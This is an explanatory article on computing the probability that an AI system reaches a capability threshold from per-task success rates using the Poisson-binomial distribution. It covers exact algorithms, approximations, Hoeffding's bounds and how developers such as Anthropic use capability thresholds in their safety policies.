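# Estimating the probability of reaching a capability threshold from per-task success rates

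## Success rates, expected scores and capability thresholds

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Many evaluations consist of several tasks, such as repairing a misconfigured server or finding the flaw in a program, and the evaluator marks each task as a success or a failure. A system that completes enough tasks counts as having reached a capability threshold, and its developer then has to respond, for example by adding safeguards before release.

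A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same system can complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next under identical conditions. An evaluator therefore has at best a probability of success for each task. The Poisson-binomial distribution can be used to combine these into the probability that the system completes enough tasks to reach the threshold. It describes the number of successes among independent attempts whose success rates may differ. The calculation requires only multiplication and addition, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the inputs and interpreting the result.

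### Tasks, runs and scores

A task is one item of an evaluation. An attempt is one try by the system at one task, and it ends in either success or failure. A run is one attempt at each task in the suite. The score S is the number of tasks the system completes in one run, so with five tasks it is a whole number from 0 to 5.

The success rate of task i, written p_i, is the probability that an attempt at the task succeeds under fixed testing conditions. The same task may have a different success rate if the system gets a better prompt, more computing time or a new tool. Evaluators can't observe a success rate directly, so they estimate it by repeating the task and counting successes. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (2025), a method paper from the AI security company Irregular, recommends repeating every evaluation several times for this reason. For now, we set aside the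 error in these estimates and treat the success rates as known.

The expected score, written μ, is the sum of the success rates. A task with a success rate of 0.9 adds one point in about nine runs out of ten and nothing in the rest, so it contributes 0.9 points per run on average. Adding up these contributions gives the average score over many runs. Despite its name, the expected score may be a number that no run can produce.

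The threshold k is the smallest score that counts as reaching the capability under the rule. The threshold probability, P(S ≥ k), is the probability that the score S is at least k.

### Variance and independence

An average score alone doesn't determine the probability of reaching a threshold, as two fair coins illustrate. Tossing both gives one head on average, but it gives no heads a quarter of the time, one head half the time, and two heads a quarter of the time. Variance, the usual measure of this spread, is the mean squared distance from the average. Here the distance is 1 in half of all tosses and 0 in the other half, so the variance is 0.5.

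These figures assume that the coins are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the result of the other. The probability that two independent events both happen is the product of their probabilities, so the probability of two heads is ½ × ½ = ¼.

If the two coins are now glued together side by side, with the same face up, they always land alike. Each coin still shows heads half the time, and the average number of heads is still 1, but the probabilities of getting zero, one or two heads change.

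| Number of heads | Separate coins | Glued coins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 0.5 | 1 |

Suppose a rule requires heads on two fair coins. Separate coins meet it in a quarter of tosses, but coins glued together so that they always match meet it in half, even though each coin still lands heads half the time. Success on different tasks can also be correlated, for instance when every task needs an internet connection that fails in some runs.

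### Five tasks and a threshold of three

Consider a suite of five tasks on which a system has success rates of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The system nearly always completes the easiest task and rarely completes the hardest. Its expected score is

μ = 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 2.2.

The rule sets the threshold at three completed tasks. How likely is a run to reach it?

The system can reach the threshold of 3 even though its expected score is 2.2, because 2.2 is an average over runs and some runs score above it. If the tasks are independent, the system completes all three of the easiest ones with probability 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.216, so more than one run in five reaches the threshold this way alone. Completing any of the nine other sets of three tasks would also reach it.

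Another reply is 44%, the average success rate across the five tasks (2.2 / 5 = 0.44). This is the chance of success on one task picked at random from the five. It stays the same however many tasks the rule requires, but the probability of reaching the threshold does not. If the rule required one completed task, the system would fall short only by failing all five, which happens in fewer than 2% of runs (0.1 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.017). If the rule required all five, the system would succeed in fewer than one run in two hundred (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 ≈ 0.004).

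If the tasks are independent, the probability of reaching a threshold of three is about 0.36. Evaluators who each ran the suite once on the same system would report "threshold reached" a little more than a third of the time and "threshold not reached" otherwise.

### Why evaluators set thresholds on task suites

AI capabilities grow gradually, but a company either applies a safeguard or does not, so a safety policy has to set the level of capability at which a safeguard applies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026), explaining the third version, described the original as based on conditional, or "if-then", commitments. If a model exceeded a certain level of capability, for example in biology that could help someone make a weapon,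 the company was to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Eleven more companies have adopted similar frameworks since 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance.

The condition in such a commitment is useful only when somebody can check it. Reasonable people can disagree indefinitely about whether a model is "good at biology", so that condition would never trigger anything. An outsider can verify that a model completed three of five specific tasks, and a company that names the number before the test has less room to reinterpret the result afterwards. Using several tasks also makes the result depend less on any single one, which a model might pass because its training data contained something very similar. Anthropic applied a rule of this kind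 to a suite of five tasks in 2024.

Evaluators can also judge capability by how success rates change with difficulty, instead of counting completed tasks. Irregular sorts its evaluations by difficulty and plots the share of successful attempts at each level. The curve normally falls from near 100% on easy tasks to near zero on the hardest. The system's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a success rate chosen in advance, such as 10%. Irregular concedes that this discards information but argues that decisions often need one clear number. The same argument applies to a rule that requires three completed tasks out of five. Both rules reduce a range of success rates to a result that decision-makers can use, and that result depends on where somebody chose to set the cutoff.

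### How developers use thresholds in 2026

Anthropic has moved away in steps from treating such cutoffs as decisive. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, the company dropped prespecified evaluations in October 2024 and instead required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each capability threshold. Its reasons were that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too conservative, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. Anthropic still had to decide yes or no for each threshold, and in version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, the assessment of a model ended in a "capability decision".

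In February 2026, Anthropic stated on its policy page that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than the company would like.

Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later. It still contains a table of capability thresholds, and the company must still discuss whether it believes its models have crossed them, but there is no longer a fixed link between test results and thresholds. Anthropic wrote that it could not give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations would determine whether a model had crossed one. The company now relies more on Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months to assess the overall danger from its models, taking safeguards into account. In the system card (the document that accompanies a new model) for Claude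 Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic described the change as one of emphasis. It had previously stressed how each evaluation bore on "binary capability thresholds", by ruling a capability in or out. It would now present its evidence, judge which thresholds the model had crossed, and explain what followed for the overall risk. Determining exactly whether a model had crossed a threshold would matter less where strong safeguards were already in place.

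Binary thresholds now matter less in Anthropic's policy, but the company still uses them. When it released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it reported on the overall level of risk, and that report included a judgment that the model had the capabilities named in one of the company's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

The thresholds in the policy also differ greatly from task counts. Under version 3.4 (July 2026) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold for automated AI research is met if either the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress is running, or is likely to run, at double its earlier pace for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Anthropic acknowledges in the changelog that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In November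 the company determined that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based this determination on the models it expects to build and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Because the determination rested on a forecast, no suite of tasks could have settled it alone. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

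### Reaching a score and having a capability

A rule such as "three of five tasks" implies that a system able to complete three of the tasks can also do the dangerous thing they stand for. Whether a score reaches the threshold and whether the threshold marks the dangerous capability are separate questions that need different evidence. Irregular's method has a separate branch for each. Testing establishes what a system can do under controlled conditions, while threat modelling, the study of who could cause which harm and by what means, establishes how much ability is worrying. Irregular gives the example of a fully autonomous attack on a large corporate network. A system that can only write deceptive emails does not pose this threat, but the risk is very different if it also has a basic ability to exploit flaws and move between machines. A count of completed tasks can hide this difference,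 because three successes at writing emails give the same score as three successes spread over the stages of an attack.

A model can reach a threshold score in biology while its danger remains uncertain. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that the tests alone were not strong evidence that it was high. It called this a "zone of ambiguity". The company supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, in part because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial ended. Success rates on such tests and the probability of reaching the threshold are both close to 1, and a more precise estimate of that probability would not have helped determine the risk.

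A system can also have the capability but fall short of the score. The cause usually suspected is weak elicitation, meaning that the testers did not get the best performance out of the system. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model write out its reasoning or keeping the best of several answers. It judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low, but even a modest underestimate can matter near a threshold. If better prompting raised the success rate on the middle task of the five from 0.4 to 0.6, the probability of completing at least three would rise from 0.36 to 0.46.

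Chance adds a further gap between score and capability. The system with a threshold probability of 0.36 completes at least three tasks in some runs and fewer in others, although its abilities are the same in all of them. The threshold probability accounts for this gap because it covers all the runs that could have happened. It measures only how likely the score is to reach the threshold. Whether three of these five tasks is the right threshold depends on what the tasks require and what an attacker would need, and the success rates contain no information about an attacker's needs.

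## The Poisson-binomial distribution and how to compute it

The threshold probability of 0.36 for the five tasks is the sum of the probabilities of scoring exactly 3, exactly 4 and exactly 5. The Poisson-binomial distribution gives these probabilities. It describes the number of successes in independent trials with unequal chances of success, which Siméon Denis Poisson studied in the nineteenth century. It also has many uses outside AI. Hong (2011), in *On Computing the Distribution Function for the Sum of Independent and Non-identical Random Indicators*, mentions predicting how many high-voltage transformers in a fleet will fail and how many companies will default on their debts. Each transformer or company has its own probability of failing or defaulting, just as each task has its own success rate. If all the rates are equal, the distribution reduces to the binomial distribution.

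### Definition, mean and variance

Let X_i equal 1 if the attempt at task i succeeds and 0 if it fails. The score on a suite of n tasks is S = X_1 + … + X_n, and it has a Poisson-binomial distribution if the attempts are independent. To find the probability of a score of exactly k, take every set A of k tasks, multiply the success rates of the tasks in A by the failure rates of the tasks outside it, and add up the results:

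P(S = k) = Σ_{|A| = k} ∏_{i in A} p_i × ∏_{i not in A} (1 − p_i).

In the running example, five such sets give a score of 4, each leaving out one task. The system fails only the hardest task with probability 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.03888. The other four sets contribute 0.01728, 0.00648, 0.00288 and 0.00048, for a total of 0.066.

The mean of the distribution is the expected score, μ = Σ p_i. For the variance, start with a single task. Its average contribution is p_i. The actual result lies 1 − p_i away from that average with probability p_i, and p_i away from it with probability 1 − p_i. The mean squared distance is therefore

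p_i(1 − p_i)² + (1 − p_i)p_i² = p_i(1 − p_i).

Variances of independent quantities add, so the variance of the score is

σ² = Σ p_i(1 − p_i).

In the running example, the variance is 0.09 + 0.24 + 0.24 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.82, so the standard deviation σ is about 0.91. Tasks with success rates near one half add the most variance. The easiest and hardest tasks each add only 0.09, because the system's result on either is nearly certain.

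The formula for the mean holds even if the tasks are correlated, but the formula for the variance does not. If two fair coins always land the same way, the formula gives a variance of 0.5 for the number of heads, but the true variance is 1.

### Why listing every combination fails

Five tasks have 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of success and failure, few enough to list by hand, and each additional task doubles the number. Thirty tasks have more than a billion patterns, and Hong considers enumeration impractical for about 30 or more tasks. A suite of 100 tasks has about 10³⁰ patterns, too many for any computer to list.

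Most of this work is unnecessary because a threshold rule of the form "at least k" depends only on how many tasks the system completed, and the definition also tracks which ones. A calculation that tracks only the number completed so far stores at most n + 1 probabilities at any point.

### Adding one task at a time

Suppose the distribution of the score on the first few tasks is known, and the evaluator adds a task with success rate p. A score of j can now arise in two ways. Either the system already had j successes and fails the new task, or it had j − 1 and completes it. This gives the recursion

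new P(j) = old P(j) × (1 − p) + old P(j − 1) × p.

The calculation starts with no tasks, so the score is certain to be 0. Each row of the table below adds one task from the running example.

| Task added | P(0) | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | | | | | |
| p = 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | | | | |
| p = 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.54 | | | |
| p = 0.4 | 0.024 | 0.268 | 0.492 | 0.216 | | |
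| p = 0.2 | 0.0192 | 0.2192 | 0.4472 | 0.2712 | 0.0432 | |
| p = 0.1 | 0.0173 | 0.1992 | 0.4244 | 0.2888 | 0.0660 | 0.0043 |

In the row for the third task, for example, the probability of a score of 2 is 0.54 × 0.6 + 0.42 × 0.4 = 0.492. Every row must add up to 1, apart from rounding, which helps to check the arithmetic. The order of the tasks changes the intermediate rows but not the last one.

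The last row is the distribution of the score for the whole suite. The most likely score is 2, and the threshold probability is 0.2888 + 0.0660 + 0.0043 = 0.359.

Statistical software often returns the cumulative distribution function instead, F(k) = P(S ≤ k). The threshold probability is then 1 − F(k − 1), so for a threshold of 3 it is 1 − F(2). Subtracting F(3) from 1 gives 0.070, the probability of completing at least four tasks. Even Hong's paper mistakenly describes F(k) in one place as the probability of "at least k successes".

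Adding the j-th task means multiplying each of the j existing probabilities once by p and once by 1 − p. The whole suite takes n(n + 1) multiplications, which is 30 for five tasks, 930 for thirty and about 10,000 for a hundred. The number of operations is therefore of order n², compared with 2ⁿ for enumeration. According to *Efficient computation for the Poisson binomial distribution*, Thomas and Taub had reduced the number of operations to about n² by 1982. Hong takes the recursion in the table from a 1984 paper by Barlow and Heidtmann in reliability engineering. That field has a close counterpart to the threshold rule in the "k-out-of-n system", a machine that works as long as at least k of its n components do.

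A second recursion, from Chen, Dempster and Liu (1994), is much less numerically reliable. It uses powers of the odds p_i/(1 − p_i), with alternating signs. A success rate of 1 makes it divide by zero, and rates close to 1 produce very large terms that have to cancel. In the running example, the easiest task has odds of 9, so it contributes 9⁵ = 59,049 to the fifth term. Hong tested both recursions on suites of 30 to 3,000 items, and this one broke down in most cases. The one in the table was accurate throughout because it only multiplies and adds non-negative numbers, so there are no large terms to cancel.

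### The same recursion in educational testing

Educational researchers have used this recursion since the 1980s to find the distribution of the number of correct answers on an exam. Lord and Wingersky (1984) describe it in *Comparison of IRT true-score and equipercentile observed-score "equatings"*, a paper about converting scores on one test into equivalent scores on another. Cai (2015), in *Lord–Wingersky Algorithm Version 2.0 for Hierarchical Item Factor Models with Applications*, calls the original description terse and the algorithm "remarkably elegant", and lists later methods that build on it.

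In item response theory, the statistical theory behind many standardised tests, the probability of a correct answer depends on both the question and the test-taker's ability. The theory assumes that answers are independent once ability is held fixed, so the recursion can be run separately at each of many ability levels, using the success rates for that level. Averaging the resulting score distributions, weighted by the share of the population at each level, gives the distribution for the whole population.

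Cai works through a test of three questions at five ability levels, from two standard deviations below average to two above, and produces a table that converts the number of correct answers into an estimate of ability. A test-taker with no correct answers receives an estimate of 0.85 standard deviations below average, with a standard error of about 0.8. Three questions evidently provide little information about a test-taker's ability, and a suite of five AI tasks has the same limitation.

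The method also covers questions with partial credit. If a question is worth up to two points, a total of j can arise in three ways instead of two, so the recursion gains one more term. An AI evaluation that awards half marks could use the same extension. Huang and Cai (2021), in *Lord–Wingersky Algorithm Version 2.5 with Applications*, report that educational and psychological testing still often uses total-point scores. Standard testing software can do the calculation. For example, a function by Lim, in *Lord-Wingersky Recursion Formula*, takes a table of probabilities for each item and returns the probability of every total score.

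### An early use for language systems

Researchers used the Poisson-binomial distribution to evaluate language software before today's large language models existed. In *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, Choshen and Abend (2018) studied programs that correct the grammar of language learners' sentences. A common measure of these programs is sentence-level accuracy, the share of sentences for which the program's output exactly matches a human annotator's correction.

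This measure penalises programs for valid corrections that no annotator happened to write. The researchers asked 50 people to correct each of 52 short sentences, and estimated from the results that a sentence had over 1,000 valid corrections on average. They then considered a hypothetical program that always produces a valid correction, chosen the way a human would choose it. Even with 20 human corrections to match against, its expected accuracy was only about 0.5.

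The chance of a match varies between sentences, because some have a few obvious corrections and others have many possible rewordings. The number of matches therefore has a Poisson-binomial distribution, as Choshen and Abend point out in an appendix. They saw this as a way to obtain the whole distribution of the accuracy, not only its average. That distribution can be used to test whether an observed accuracy is surprisingly high or low. They published code for the calculation.

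### The generating function

The recursion is a form of polynomial multiplication. Give each task the factor 1 − p_i + p_i z, in which z stands for one success. The product of all the factors is the probability generating function of the score:

G(z) = ∏ (1 − p_i + p_i z).

When the product is multiplied out, the coefficient of z^k is the probability of k successes. The two easiest tasks of the running example give

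(0.1 + 0.9z)(0.4 + 0.6z) = 0.04 + 0.42z + 0.54z²,

and these coefficients are the entries in the second task's row of the table. Multiplying by a further factor carries out one more step of the recursion.

The generating function also shows which score distributions independent tasks can produce. Each factor is zero at z = −(1 − p_i)/p_i, a real number, so all the roots of G(z) are real. Tang and Tang's (2019) survey of the mathematical results, *The Poisson Binomial Distribution*, presents the converse theorem that any probability distribution on the scores 0 to n whose polynomial has only real roots is a Poisson-binomial distribution for some set of success rates. The polynomial for the glued coins, 0.5 + 0.5z², is zero only at the imaginary numbers i and −i, so no pair of independent coins, however biased, could give two heads half the time and no heads the other half.

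### The Fourier method for large suites

A polynomial of degree n has n + 1 coefficients, and its values at n + 1 different points are enough to recover them. The Fourier method therefore calculates the generating function at n + 1 convenient points and uses those values to recover its coefficients, which are the probabilities.

The convenient points lie equally spaced around the unit circle in the complex plane, at z_l = exp(2πil/(n + 1)) for l = 0, 1, …, n, where i is the square root of −1. At each point the n factors multiply to a single complex number, x_l = ∏ (1 − p_j + p_j z_l). The probabilities then follow from the discrete Fourier transform of these numbers:

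P(S = k) = (1/(n + 1)) Σ_l x_l z_l^(−k).

The two easiest tasks need three points, z = 1 and the points 120 degrees to either side of it. The generating function always equals 1 at z = 1, and here it equals −0.44 − 0.104i and −0.44 + 0.104i at the other two. The probability of no successes is the average of the three values, (1 − 0.44 − 0.44)/3 = 0.04, as in the table. The imaginary parts cancel because the points come in mirror-image pairs, which also means that a program only has to calculate about half of the values.

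Hong derived this formula and turned it into an algorithm using the fast Fourier transform, which takes of order n log n steps. When all the success rates differ, the slower part is calculating n + 1 products of n factors each, which takes of order n² steps. *Fast Algorithms for Exact Confidence Intervals in Randomized Experiments with Binary Outcomes* (2026) uses Hong's method and gives a total running time of order n log n, but for a special case built from only two kinds of random variable.

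In Hong's timings, the recursion and the Fourier method each took under ten milliseconds for suites of up to 500 items. From 1,000 items, the Fourier method was faster. It also used less memory than the recursion, which needed about 4 gigabytes at 15,000 items. A program can avoid using this much memory by keeping only the latest row of the recursion, since each row depends only on the one before it. For suites of the size AI evaluators usually run, both methods are effectively instant, and the recursion is easier to program and check.

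The two methods differ more when the probabilities are extremely small. The Fourier method adds and subtracts numbers of ordinary size to get a tiny one, so rounding errors can be larger than the answer. *Exactly computing the tail of the Poisson-Binomial Distribution* (2020) gives an algorithm that avoids such errors by shifting the distribution before the calculation, so that the scores of interest are no longer rare. An evaluator who wants to know whether a threshold probability is 0.36 or 0.46 doesn't need this algorithm.

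Convolution methods also speed up the computation. They split a suite into groups, find each group's distribution, and combine the results by multiplying polynomials, which the fast Fourier transform can speed up. *A simple and fast method for computing the Poisson binomial distribution function* (2018) develops this approach and demonstrates it on an image-processing problem. An R package by Junge includes these algorithms and Hong's, so an evaluator only has to supply the success rates.

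### Three approximations

Before exact calculation became this fast, statisticians usually replaced the Poisson-binomial distribution with a simpler one. Approximations still save time when a program has to repeat the calculation very often. For example, one of Hong's earlier projects, on predicting equipment failures, needed the distribution function 10,000 times to calibrate its predictions. Some evaluators may also approximate without noticing, by calculating as if every task had the average success rate.

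The binomial approximation gives all five tasks of the running example the average rate of 0.44. The normal approximation uses a bell curve with the same mean and variance as the score. The Poisson approximation needs only the expected score μ. It uses the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events, in which the probability of k events is e^(−μ)μ^k/k!.

| Method | Variance | P(S ≥ 3) | P(S ≥ 4) |
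|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.82 | 0.359 | 0.070 |
| Binomial, all rates 0.44 | 1.23 | 0.389 | 0.121 |
| Normal, with continuity correction | 0.82 | 0.370 | 0.076 |
| Poisson | 2.20 | 0.377 | 0.181 |

At a threshold of three, all the approximations are within about 0.03 of the exact probability. At a threshold of four, the binomial approximation is too high by a factor of about 1.7 and the Poisson by a factor of about 2.6. An approximation that is close at one threshold may therefore be far off at the next.

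The binomial approximation has the right mean but too much variance. Tang and Tang give the exact relation, in which p̄ is the average rate:

σ² = np̄(1 − p̄) − Σ (p_i − p̄)².

The first term is the binomial variance, here 1.232. The second, here 0.412, measures how far the success rates lie from their average. Subtracting it from the first gives the true variance of 0.82. A suite with some easy and some hard tasks has a more predictable score than a suite of equally difficult ones, because the system nearly always completes the easy tasks and nearly always fails the hard ones. The binomial approximation omits the second term, so it makes both very low and very high scores too likely. It gives a score of 0 a probability of 0.055, when the true figure is 0.017. This follows from a more general inequality between the two distributions, which also affects what an expected score can imply.

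Ehm's bound, also in Tang and Tang's survey, limits the error of the binomial approximation. The bound grows with the same sum of squared differences from the average rate. In the running example, it limits the error in any threshold probability to at most 0.27. The largest actual error is about 0.055, in the probability of at least two successes.

The normal approximation does better because it matches the variance as well as the mean. Its main difficulty is that a bell curve is continuous but a score is a whole number. The continuity correction treats a score of 3 as the interval from 2.5 to 3.5, so the probability of reaching a threshold of 3 is the area above 2.5. Without the correction, the estimate is 0.19 if the threshold is written as "at least 3" and 0.59 if it is written as "more than 2", although the two mean the same thing for a whole-number score.

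A bell curve is also symmetric, while the distribution in the running example has a slightly longer tail on the right. Hong recommends a refined version of the normal approximation, due to Volkova, that corrects for this skewness. He found it more accurate than the ordinary version in almost all of his simulations. On the five tasks, the refinement improves the estimated probability of at least three successes from 0.370 to 0.363 but worsens the estimate for at least four from 0.076 to 0.079. Hong's simulations used 10 to 15,000 items, and corrections of this type work best when there are many items.

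The Poisson approximation is the least suitable of the three for this suite. A Poisson distribution's variance always equals its mean, here 2.2, which is nearly three times the true variance. It also has no upper limit, so it assigns a probability of 0.025 to scores of 6 or more, which are impossible with five tasks. Its good result at a threshold of three is largely luck, because it underestimates the probability of a score of exactly 3 by 0.092 and overestimates the probability of 4 or more by 0.110, and these errors nearly cancel. At a threshold of four, only the overestimate remains.

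### Le Cam's theorem

The Poisson approximation works well when every success rate is small. Lucien Le Cam made this precise in 1960 with a bound on the total error, added up over all possible scores:

Σ_k |P(S = k) − e^(−μ)μ^k/k!| < 2 Σ p_i².

The error in any threshold probability is at most half of this total. With 100 tasks that each have a success rate of 0.01, the sum of squares is 0.01, so by the theorem every threshold probability is correct to within 0.01. A suite of tasks on which the system almost never succeeds could meet this condition.

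In the running example, the sum of squares is 0.81 + 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 1.38, so the bound on the total error is 2.76. This bound is uninformative because the probabilities in each distribution add up to 1, so the total error can never exceed 2. The actual total error is about 0.50. The easiest task alone contributes 0.81 of the 1.38, and two tasks with its success rate of 0.9 are enough to push the bound above 2 for any suite, however hard the other tasks are.

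Later work sharpened the bound by multiplying the sum of squares by (1 − e^(−μ))/μ, and the result directly limits the error in a threshold probability. Tang and Tang print the divisor as 2μ, which cannot be right. For a single task with a success rate of 1, a score of 0 is impossible, but the Poisson approximation gives it a probability of 0.37. That error is larger than the 0.32 the printed formula would allow. With the divisor μ, the bound for the running example is 0.56. The threshold probability must therefore lie within 0.56 of 0.377, which rules out only values above 0.94.

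The general error bound for the normal approximation is no more helpful at this size. Tang and Tang's survey gives a bound of 0.7915/σ for the version without a continuity correction, which is 0.87 for the five tasks. Guaranteeing an error below 0.05 would require a σ of about 16, and so a variance of about 250. Each task contributes at most 0.25 to the variance, so that would take at least a thousand tasks. The recursion gives the exact answer for the five tasks with 30 multiplications.

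## What an expected score implies about reaching a threshold

Suppose an evaluator reports only that a system completed 2.2 of five tasks on average. Many sets of five success rates, including the running example, are consistent with this report, and their probabilities of reaching the threshold can differ. If the tasks are independent and the threshold is three, the probability ranges from 0.187 to 0.394. How much an expected score narrows this range depends mainly on how far the score is from the threshold and how many tasks the suite has.

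### Why unequal rates reduce the spread

As the binomial approximation showed, unequal success rates make the variance of the score smaller than the binomial variance. To derive the exact relation, write each task's variance p_i(1 − p_i) as p_i − p_i². With p̄ as the average rate, adding up the tasks gives

σ² = np̄ − Σ p_i².

The differences p_i − p̄ add up to zero, so Σ p_i² = np̄² + Σ (p_i − p̄)². Substituting this gives

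σ² = np̄(1 − p̄) − Σ (p_i − p̄)².

For the running example, this is the 1.232 − 0.412 = 0.82 found earlier.

The subtracted term is the variance that would come from choosing tasks at random. Suppose the evaluator drew a task at random from the suite five times, with repeats allowed, instead of running each task once. Each draw would succeed with probability 0.44, so the score would have a binomial distribution with variance 1.232. Some of that variance would arise because one run might contain mostly easy tasks and another mostly hard ones. A real run contains each task exactly once, which removes this source of variation. Similarly, Tang and Tang point out that, for a given sample size, a survey that samples each community separately gives a better estimate than one that samples at random from the whole population.

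With an expected score of 2.2, the variance is largest when all five rates are 0.44. It is smallest, at 0.16, when the system always completes two tasks, never completes two others, and completes the fifth with probability 0.2.

### Hoeffding's inequalities

A larger variance makes scores far from the average more likely overall, but variance alone doesn't determine the probability of any particular threshold. Hoeffding (1956), in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*, proved more precise results. For independent tasks with a given expected score μ:

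- if the threshold k is at least μ + 1, equal rates give the highest threshold probability;
- if k is at most μ, equal rates give the lowest.

For a given expected score, unusually good and unusually bad runs are most common when every task has the same success rate. Equal rates therefore maximize the chance that a system reaches the threshold when its expected score is well below it, and the chance that it falls short when its expected score is above it. *Remembering Wassily Hoeffding* (2009) describes the binomial as the least concentrated of all Poisson-binomial distributions with a given expectation.

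The table gives the possible range of the threshold probability for five independent tasks with an expected score of 2.2.

| Threshold | Lowest possible | Running example | Equal rates of 0.44 | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.945 | 0.983 | 0.945 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.784 | 0.729 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.187 | 0.359 | 0.389 | 0.394 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.070 | 0.121 | 0.121 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

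At thresholds of 1 and 2, the highest possible probability is 1 because the system might complete two tasks every time. At 4 and 5, the lowest is 0 because two of the tasks might be impossible for it. The expected score therefore guarantees only a minimum probability at the two lower thresholds and only a maximum at the two higher ones. For example, if μ is 2.2, the system completes at least four tasks in at most 12% of runs, and it may never do so.

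Hoeffding also proved that equal rates minimise the probability that the score falls within any range of whole numbers around μ, apart from the full range of 0 to n. In the running example, the score is 2 or 3 in 71% of runs, compared with 61% if every rate were 0.44. A third theorem shows that equal rates give the highest average for any quantity that grows faster and faster with the score, such as its square. If each additional completed task added more to the potential harm than the one before, a suite of equally difficult tasks would therefore give the highest average harm for its expected score.

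All these results require independence. They imply that if two independent coins average one head between them, the probability of two heads is at most a quarter, a limit the glued coins exceed.

### The gap between μ and μ + 1

Hoeffding's two inequalities do not cover thresholds strictly between μ and μ + 1. The running example has such a threshold, since 3 lies between 2.2 and 3.2. If every task in the example had the same success rate, the probability of reaching the threshold would be 0.389, slightly below the highest possible for that expected score.

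Hoeffding also showed that, for any threshold and expected score, the highest and lowest probabilities of reaching the threshold each occur in a suite where all the success rates other than 0 and 1 are equal. Checking only suites of this kind is therefore enough to find the extremes. Kleiner (2026) gives a short proof in *Why Distance Two Is Exceptional for Poisson–Binomial Point Probabilities* and traces the idea back to Chebyshev.

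The proof changes two rates at a time. Call them x and y, keep their sum fixed, and let T be the score on all the other tasks. A run reaches the threshold k in one of three ways: T is already at least k, T is k − 1 and the system completes at least one of the two tasks, or T is k − 2 and it completes both. Adding these up gives

Suppose the task outcomes are independent, and let S be the total number of successes. Pick two tasks with success rates x and y, and let T be the number of successes on the remaining tasks. The probability of reaching a threshold of k successes is then P(S ≥ k) = P(T ≥ k) + (x + y)P(T = k − 1) + xy[P(T = k − 2) − P(T = k − 1)].

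Since x + y is fixed, only the product xy can change. It is largest when the two rates are equal and shrinks as they move apart. Making the rates more equal therefore raises the threshold probability if the bracket is positive and lowers it if the bracket is negative.

In the running example, the easiest and hardest tasks have success rates of 0.9 and 0.1. The other three tasks give a score of 1 with probability 0.464 and a score of 2 with probability 0.296, so for a threshold of three the bracket is 0.464 − 0.296 = 0.168. Replacing both rates with 0.5 raises their product from 0.09 to 0.25, which raises the probability of reaching the threshold from 0.359 to 0.386. For a threshold of two, the bracket is negative, and the same replacement lowers the probability from 0.784 to 0.740.

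If a suite already has the highest possible threshold probability, no such change can raise it. Any two rates strictly between 0 and 1 must therefore be equal, unless the bracket is zero. If the bracket is zero, the evaluator can move the two rates apart, without changing the probability, until one reaches 0 or 1. Repeating this for every pair leaves each rate at 0, 1 or a single common value. The argument for the lowest probability is similar.

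For five tasks and an expected score of 2.2, only nine sets of rates have this form, few enough to check by hand. The probability of completing at least three tasks is lowest when two tasks are certain and the other three each have a rate of 0.2/3 ≈ 0.067. The system then needs just one success on those three, which happens with probability 1 − 0.933³ ≈ 0.187. The probability is highest when two tasks are impossible and the other three each have a rate of 2.2/3 ≈ 0.733. The system then needs to complete all three, which happens with probability 0.733³ ≈ 0.394.

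The two suites have the same expected score, but the system reaches the threshold twice as often on one as on the other. An evaluator who saw the results for each task would also see that the system has mastered two tasks in the first suite and has almost no ability on the rest, while in the second it is fairly good at three.

### Which side of one half

Evaluators often mainly want to know whether a system is more likely than not to reach the threshold k, and the expected score μ is usually enough to tell. The probability of reaching the threshold is more than one half if μ is at least k, and less than one half if μ is at most k − 1.

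The rule follows from a result about the median, the score that splits the distribution in half. *Mutual information of Contingency Tables and Related Inequalities* (Harremoës, 2014) includes a proof that when the expected score on independent tasks is a whole number, it is also the median. The proof reduces the problem to tasks with equal success rates, and *On monotonicity of Ramanujan function for binomial random variables* (2018) describes the result for that case as well known.

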